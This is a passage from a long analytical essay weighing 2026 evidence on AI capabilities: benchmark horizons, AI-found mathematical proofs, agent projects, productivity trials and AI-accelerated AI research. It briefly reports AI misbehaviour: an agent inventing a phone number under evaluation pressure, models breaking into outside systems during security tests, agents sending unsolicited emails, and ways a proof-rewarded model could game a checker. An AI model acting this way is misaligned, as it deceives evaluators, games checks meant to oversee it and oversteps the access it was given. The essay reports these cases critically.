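Much of that gap could still come from differences in what METR and the companies count. METR times people who are new to the task and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert with the usual background knowledge would need. If an OpenAI engineer needs 20 minutes to fix a bug that would take a newcomer to the code two hours, the job counts as six times longer on METR's scale, although the AI is no better or worse at it.

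Impossible requests could have a similar effect, according to one of the objections Naam lists having received. Real employees sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver from the information given, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5.

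Multiplying the effects in these two invented examples gives a roughly 33-fold gap. The real effects may be much smaller, but the examples show that an 80% horizon is too sensitive to such details for the ratio to measure how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's ability. A 50% horizon would be less sensitive, because a few impossible requests matter less when half the attempts may fail.

Other evidence suggests that part of the gap is real. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR also expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable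 work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A gap of 33-fold or 41-fold is well within that range, so Naam's finding counts more against applying METR's chart to all work than against METR's own findings.

Naam's comparison includes little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Anthropic has not published comparable figures. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

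For forecasting, the growth rate matters more than the gap's size. If horizons on company work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months (log₂ 33 × 3.6). Naam argues that the delay is getting longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if the slower growth continues on work of the same difficulty, METR's chart will become a steadily worse guide to what companies can delegate, even if it remains accurate for programming tasks that a computer can check.

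## Striking single results: proofs, discoveries and long agent projects

In 2026 AI systems solved several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. METR's method can't measure these results because nobody can say how many hours of skilled work such a problem takes, but the results also don't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark tasks. Sceptics expect experts to find that striking announcements are overstated, as happened in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

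### From contest problems to open ones

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for school students. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes this as the tipping point for AI in mathematics. A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, according to the news agency AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

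These are still exam results. The Olympiad's problems are new each year, but developers can train on decades of old ones, and the organisers choose problems they know a gifted teenager can solve in a few hours.

An open problem has no known solution that could leak into the training data, and nobody chose it because it was solvable. A developer can still train a model on thousands of similar solved problems, but if that training enables the model to solve a problem that experts couldn't, the model has learned more than how to pass an exam. Useful hints can also leak from published methods or other people's unfinished work. These may reduce the credit a system deserves, but they don't make its answer less correct.

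Some of the first successes came from outside the laboratories. Nature reported that Liam Price, an amateur in England who had not been to university, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem, number 1196, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

A more famous Erdős problem fell in May 2026. Take n points in a plane and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. By arranging the points in a suitable grid, Erdős could get about

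n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as n grows, and in 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed amount δ above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1 + δ) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. The exact rate of growth is still unknown, though mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the exponent can't exceed 4/3.

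The model found a proof that no one else had found in 80 years, but mathematicians had to extract and rewrite the argument. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* summarises the complaint that the result was therefore oversold, which is fair if anyone suggests that the model did everything.

In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved most of the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If a second polynomial map can undo the first, the first map's determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. The conjecture was that the reverse also holds, so any polynomial map with a constant,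 non-zero determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, a mathematician computes the map's Jacobian determinant and then shows that two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but leaves the two-dimensional case open. The headline of Roytburg's report for *Fortune* (2026) described the pace of such results as a "very rapid and very unsettling change".

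In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had still not solved anything in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems. It also reported that AI was no closer than people to solving the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model. The agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning a quantity in the equations can become infinite.

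A dispute over credit began before the announcement, as rumours about the proof's origins spread among mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent months on his own proof, and Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports his questions about how OpenAI had produced one so fast. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the question of whether OpenAI's models could have used data from two mathematicians working on a similar result. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If the models did have such help, they contributed less than OpenAI's announcement implied. Yet Scientific American also reports that Buckmaster, who had more reason than most to play the result down, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov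 moment", referring to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

### Why a machine-checked proof is hard to game

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x.

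On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words as quoted by Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

A model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts could in principle cheat by proving an easier statement, adding an extra assumption or exploiting a fault in the checking software. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that on 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask of any AI-made Lean proof: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other one, and whether the proof is valid.

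Volunteers answered all four within a day of the release, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not word it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the one in Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran these checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

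Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Using that tool would be a weakness if nobody else had repeated the tests.

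A proof checker examines every step of an argument that covers every case, whereas the tests in SWE-bench Verified run a program on a few examples and can miss faults elsewhere. Few other kinds of work can be graded this reliably. Training a model hard against a proof checker mostly pushes it towards valid proofs, because the checker accepts little else.

### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

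The checks established that the hypothesis is true but not why, and Cornelißen noted at the time that nobody yet understood the proof. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked it by computer. Reading this version at the same speed would take less than three days, though understanding it would take much longer.

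Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to results of this kind because AI companies use major unsolved problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog, they accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". But according to the fullest summary, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, they see solving a problem as only a tool and a proxy for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea on the way, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the idea until students could learn it. The medallists worry that if companies optimise for the number of problems solved, they may produce many true-or-false verdicts but few usable ideas.

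This is Goodhart's law applied to research, and even a perfect proof checker wouldn't prevent it, because the checker tests only whether the proof is valid. The medallists also objected to rushed announcements that left no time to identify the new methods or credit earlier work. They worried about training too, because mathematicians give students problems to develop their research skills, and that practice may be hard to keep up when a machine can supply the answer.

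The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers publicly explained why he had not signed it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". Nguyen points out that mathematicians already accept proofs no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages written over decades. He says it may also take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's proof.

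The comparison is good but incomplete, because people wrote the classification and each part had authors who could explain it. When the Riemann proof was certified, hardly anyone had begun to explain it. It may take years to find out whether the proof yields a method that others can use, and the answer will affect how much the proof is worth to mathematics. The answer has little bearing on whether AI can find such proofs, which the medallists themselves concede.

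### An enzyme system in the DNA databases

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and scientists have adapted for editing genes. If all the agents ran throughout, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours.

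Outsiders can confirm that a sequence is in a database and that it resembles known ones. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and by early October nobody knew. A system that resembles CRISPR may be a useful tool or just a curiosity, so the evidence did not support everything the comparison implied.

The find may also not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that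 its biology team could not read them.

If Mestre is right that a university team had already reached the same finding, the system is probably real and worth noticing, and agents that found it independently did skilled work. But the discovery was then less new than the announcement implied. If Anthropic's staff pointed the agents towards the right kind of sequence, much of the skill was the staff's. Only a full record of the instructions and the search could show whether they did.

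### Apps, a compiler and a shop

Agents have also taken on long practical projects. Kapoor and colleagues coined the term "open-world evaluation" for a close study of an agent on one or a few long, real tasks, judged mainly by reading what the agent did. In their first such evaluation, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes. Apple then took ten days to approve it.

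People had to step in five times. The researchers counted four as unavoidable, because Apple requires a person for steps such as approving the release and because the scaffold crashed once. They admit that blaming the scaffold rather than the agent for the crash was a judgement call. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it lost track of where the login details for Apple's site were and had to ask.

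Reading the logs revealed behaviour that the successful outcome would have hidden, including the made-up telephone number. The researchers had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. More impressively, while waiting for Apple, the agent reorganised its own work without prompting and cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. The run went smoothly partly because of preparation, which took about eight hours of a person's time and two rehearsals.

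The most ambitious of these software projects was a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write one from scratch for about $20,000. It could compile Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, enthusiasts said the agents had done months of expert work in days, but critics thought a good compiler engineer would have delivered a much better product.

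Both were right. Carlini acknowledges in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that the compiler's output ran more slowly than that of GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off, and that the compiler relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Compilers are also a favourable test, with advantages that open mathematical problems lack. Engineers have specified C precisely, collections of test programs exist, and the code of several good compilers is public, so a model has probably seen many of them in training.

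Claude has been less successful at running a business. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put it in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office, with real customers, stock and money. In the first round, in 2025, Claude sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to people who asked and lost money. In the second round, the companies used newer models and added procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the shop mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk Claude into bad deals. Both the newer models and the procedures contributed to the improvement, but the report doesn't separate their effects.

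Unlike a test suite, customers who haggle for fun look for weaknesses and change their approach when one fails. In AI Village, another open-ended project, in which several agents pursue general goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues also found that agents still fail easily when they have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. They note that often only the people who run such projects write them up, with little independent checking. Anthropic, for example, supplied the model for both the compiler and the shop and published the reports on them.

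### The case that the announcements were hype

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, reject the whole run of announcements. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), they argue that the claims look much weaker once specialists examine them, and that companies describe their software in human terms to make it seem more powerful than it is. Their essay appeared on 22 September, two months before the Riemann proof. Some of the announcements they list have held up much better than others.

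The earliest is Anthropic's claim in April that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding flaws in software. Real flaws are easy to verify because a program's developers can reproduce and fix them, and Anthropic's agents have found some in the web browser Firefox. But a list of flaws doesn't show how most experts would have done with the same time and budget. Without that comparison, Gebru and Bender have good reason to doubt that Mythos is better than most experts, though not that it can find real flaws.

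Models from several companies also entered real outside systems during security tests. Gebru and Bender attribute this to the companies' poor security. Careless testing does explain why the models had the opportunity, but they also needed the ability to get into those systems.

Gebru and Bender say the mathematical results were less new than they seemed. Weil's 2025 mistake and the dispute over Navier–Stokes both give this some support. Their claim is much harder to defend for the Jacobian conjecture, which experts had tried to settle since 1939 and which a short calculation now shows to be false. The Riemann proof has since weakened the general claim further.

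The last item on Gebru and Bender's list is the resignation of an Anthropic engineer, who warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading straight for self-improving superintelligence. The warning came from someone with inside knowledge and attracted a lot of attention, but Gebru and Bender are right not to count it as a result, because it is a forecast and no one can check it.

Their point about language holds however capable the models are. A phrase such as "rogue model" makes a security failure sound like the software's decision and draws attention away from the company that built the software and set up the test. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) goes further and argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, not because it describes AI wrongly. On that view, a correct proof can serve as hype as well as a false claim can. This is a serious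 political argument, but in making it Green concedes the question of capability, or at least sets it aside.

Commercial motives are another reason for suspicion. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic might publish claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before it sells shares to the public. This suspicion is reasonable when a claim rests on the company's own measurements, because outsiders can't test the model themselves. It is less reasonable for a proof, which others can check without access to the model.

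### Feasibility, reliability and breadth

A single success proves that something is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it will happen again. If an agent completes a project in its only attempt, its true success rate could easily be one in two, and even a rate of one in twenty would occasionally produce that result. Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the success rate for a given budget alongside the best case.

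Companies rarely announce their failures, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a laboratory tries its model on 500 open problems, solves five, and publishes only those five correct proofs. Readers can't tell whether the model solves every problem it tries or one in a hundred. That success rate matters to a mathematician who wants help with a particular problem.

A low success rate is tolerable if failures are easy to detect. With a proof checker, a laboratory can run thousands of agents and keep the one proof that works. A shopkeeper can't pick the best of many attempts in this way. This is probably part of the reason AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis within a year of being talked into giving away snacks while running a shop, and why even a deep proof is poor evidence about work in which every attempt counts.

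Feats that only a laboratory can afford should still be taken seriously. Kapoor and colleagues value open-world evaluations mainly as early warnings, because what an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They told Apple about their results four weeks before publication so that it could prepare for agents submitting apps in bulk. Apple needs to prepare even if most of those agents fail, because a spammer can submit more apps.

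## Trials and estimates of how much AI speeds up work

Proofs and compilers show what AI can do when somebody runs it for days and keeps the best result. Most people use AI as a tool in a job they still do themselves, and they care about uplift, the change in their speed or output from working with AI. Uplift is hard to measure because a person can't do the same job for the first time both with and without AI. Randomised trials deal with this by choosing at random who uses AI, or on which tasks.

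### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Sceptics most often cite a trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that most earlier research had found large gains. In one experiment, programmers worked 56% faster with AI, but their task was to build a very basic web server, and models had probably seen many of those in training. Studies of real workplaces had found that output rose by 14–51%, measured in lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three.

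METR tried to avoid both problems. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features they planned to work on, 246 in all, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI on it. If they could, they were free to pick any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens. The developers reported how long each task took, including the time they spent responding to reviewers. METR then calculated

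S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks on which AI was allowed were slightly harder, and the analysis corrected for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still thought it had cut it by 20%. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they were finishing in 80 minutes when they were taking 119. Outside experts did worse, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general.

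The developers could always leave AI off, so the slowdown reflects their judgement about when to use it as well as the tools' ability. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' over-optimism about AI. The developers also knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were big and complicated, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Waiting for answers took only 4% of their time, and there was no clear sign that people got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Because the study included so few developers, these explanations are more tentative than the slowdown itself.

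Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. They may have been content to finish later if they were less tired, but if only time is measured, the slower work looks like a pure loss.

The trial is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that a model can do well on programming benchmarks and still save an expert no time. In preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for these projects, but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. METR's later study of maintainers found similar faults in code that had passed its tests. Someone has to fix these faults, which a grader that checks only the core would miss. But the developers were experts working on code they knew, and Becker and colleagues think AI may save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

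### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they do not trust the results.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
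| 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result shows that AI saved time. But the estimates probably understate the time saved. By late 2025 many developers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and a growing share refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

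Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same amount of time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, an average saving of 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first 70, the trial will show a saving of 5%. That result is correct for those 70 tasks, but random assignment can't correct for leaving out the other 30.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people mostly gave up on the long tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should, which again hides some of AI's benefit. It is harder to tell whether other problems make the benefit look larger or smaller. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some had started to choose tasks that suited AI, so AI may save more time on those tasks than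 it would on the work they used to do.

METR (2026) believes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The returning developers' result looks much better than the first trial's, but six of the original 16 are missing from it. If METR instead assigned each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to take part.

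### Comparing one model with another

Researchers can avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that did this. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new material. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

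The pilot compared two models and had no group working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.3 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.3 times as fast (1.3 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast (1.8 / 1.19).

The pilot is evidence that newer models improve on more than tests, because the people using the newer model finished their work sooner. But the task suited AI, because a script's running time is easy to measure and developers can train models on thousands of similar exercises. The participants also didn't have to define the task themselves, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try.

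A less controlled comparison comes from the US government's restriction on Fable 5, which forced programmers back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, for about two and a half weeks from 12 June 2026. Yining Hua of Harvard compared how much of the programmers' work was accepted by projects before and during the interruption. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article that needs some caution, the rate barely changed. Adopting a coding agent in the first place had made a much larger difference.

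Hua's result and METR's could both be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so the programmers had less to lose. Projects also accept changes only as fast as people can review them, and some of the work accepted in those weeks must have begun earlier. A count of accepted changes also does not show whether people attempted harder ones with the better model. Still, the finding is a warning to companies that expect a higher benchmark score to produce more finished work.

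### Social scientists with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on the newest large trial outside the software industry, which began in March 2026 and covers academic research. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 randomly chosen participants two months of free access to Claude Code. It then surveyed them and a control group for six months.

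Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. They used AI more often than the control group for cleaning data (34% vs. 25%), analysis (42% vs. 35%) and checking whether results held up under different assumptions (39% vs. 28%). After the free months, 31% paid to continue.

Six months is a short time in social science, where a paper can easily take more than a year, so the extra projects may still turn into papers. They may also be abandoned, if AI has made projects easier to start but no easier to finish. The two groups' habits also did not differ much. If free access changed how one researcher in ten worked, and each of those doubled their output, the group's average would rise by only 10%, which could be hard to detect in a count of papers.

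Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated judge rated their work more highly. But researchers who are productive anyway may be quicker to try new tools, so this comparison can't show on its own that the agents raise output. In the trial, which assigned access at random, the number of papers didn't rise. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no obvious reason to want that result.

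Publishing a paper is also a much harder test of usefulness than completing one step of the research. An agent may clean the data in an afternoon, but somebody still has to find a question worth asking and persuade reviewers that the answer is right. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found a comparable gap between the models' knowledge and what their users achieved with it.

### Speed and value in workers' own estimates

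In surveys, people report much larger gains from AI than these trials found. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR (2026) surveyed 349 people, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

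People can become much faster without producing much more of value, because AI changes what they choose to do. Suppose a researcher without AI spends a 40-hour week analysing data. With AI, the same analysis takes 30 hours, and the researcher uses the other ten to build interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. There are then three possible answers to the question of how much AI helped:

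- On the old work, the researcher is 1.33 times as fast (40 / 30).
- On everything done that week, the researcher is three times as fast (120 / 40).
- If the charts are worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the week's work is 1.1 times as valuable.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* draws the same three-way distinction. METR's 2025 trial was closest to the first measure, because developers listed their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Employers usually care most about value, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

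The survey answers may be too high even as estimates of value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

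Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work in March 2025 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI. METR's first trial, which was running at that time, measured a slowdown. The two results don't contradict each other, because the people and measures were different, but the developers in the trial also believed AI was speeding them up. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.80). If the survey's respondents made the same mistake, the threefold speed-up they reported would really be twofold. This is only a rough guide, because the tools had changed and people may have become better at judging them.

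In one check that pointed the other way, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. That would be surprising if the tools did nothing, although METR had to rely on Claude's estimates of the salaries, and people may say they would pay more than they actually would. The survey is more useful for tracking opinion over time. If METR asks the same people again in March 2027, it can compare their answers with the 2.5-fold gain they now expect.

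### Code output at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' engineers use the best models heavily, and some of their work is public. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to write it without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each contributor each day.

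| Quarter | Working days in the data | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do more than 24 hours' work in a day by hand, so the last column should contain only days on which AI did a large part of the work. The rise since late 2025 is large, and it happened in software that people use. But the first quarter's 2% is only two days, and even in the latest quarter, three days in four produced less than 12 hours' worth of code.

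Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built something simpler or left the code out rather than spend 30 hours writing it by hand. The researcher in the example would likewise have gone without the charts.

The hours are also uncertain. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also had to guess from timestamps when people had done the work. An engineer who worked on something for three days but recorded it all on the third would appear to have done three days' work in one. Epoch repeated the estimates for 20 changes, first letting the AI models reason at greater length and then also giving them the full code change and tools for reading files. The results were similar, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

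Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies an uplift of more than two times for individual researchers. That estimate depends especially on how quickly he assumes extra code loses value as people write more of it.

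### The rate of progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR tried to determine whether AI was speeding up AI development. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which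 would make its later progress look faster than it was.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible reason for a company with competitors. METR also says much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

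If the estimate is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra did not take part in the assessment. In a simple version of the argument, half of past progress came from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If the first half continues at its old rate, total progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

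rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving algorithms three times as fast would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises it to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

The two figures agree less well than they seem to. Starting from METR's lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation requires algorithms to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes only about three times as much labour (1.8²). The staff's figure is also self-reported, and METR has found self-reports unreliable. It's unclear, too, whether the staff were thinking of speed or value, since a researcher who runs 12 times as many experiments may not have learned 12 times as much.

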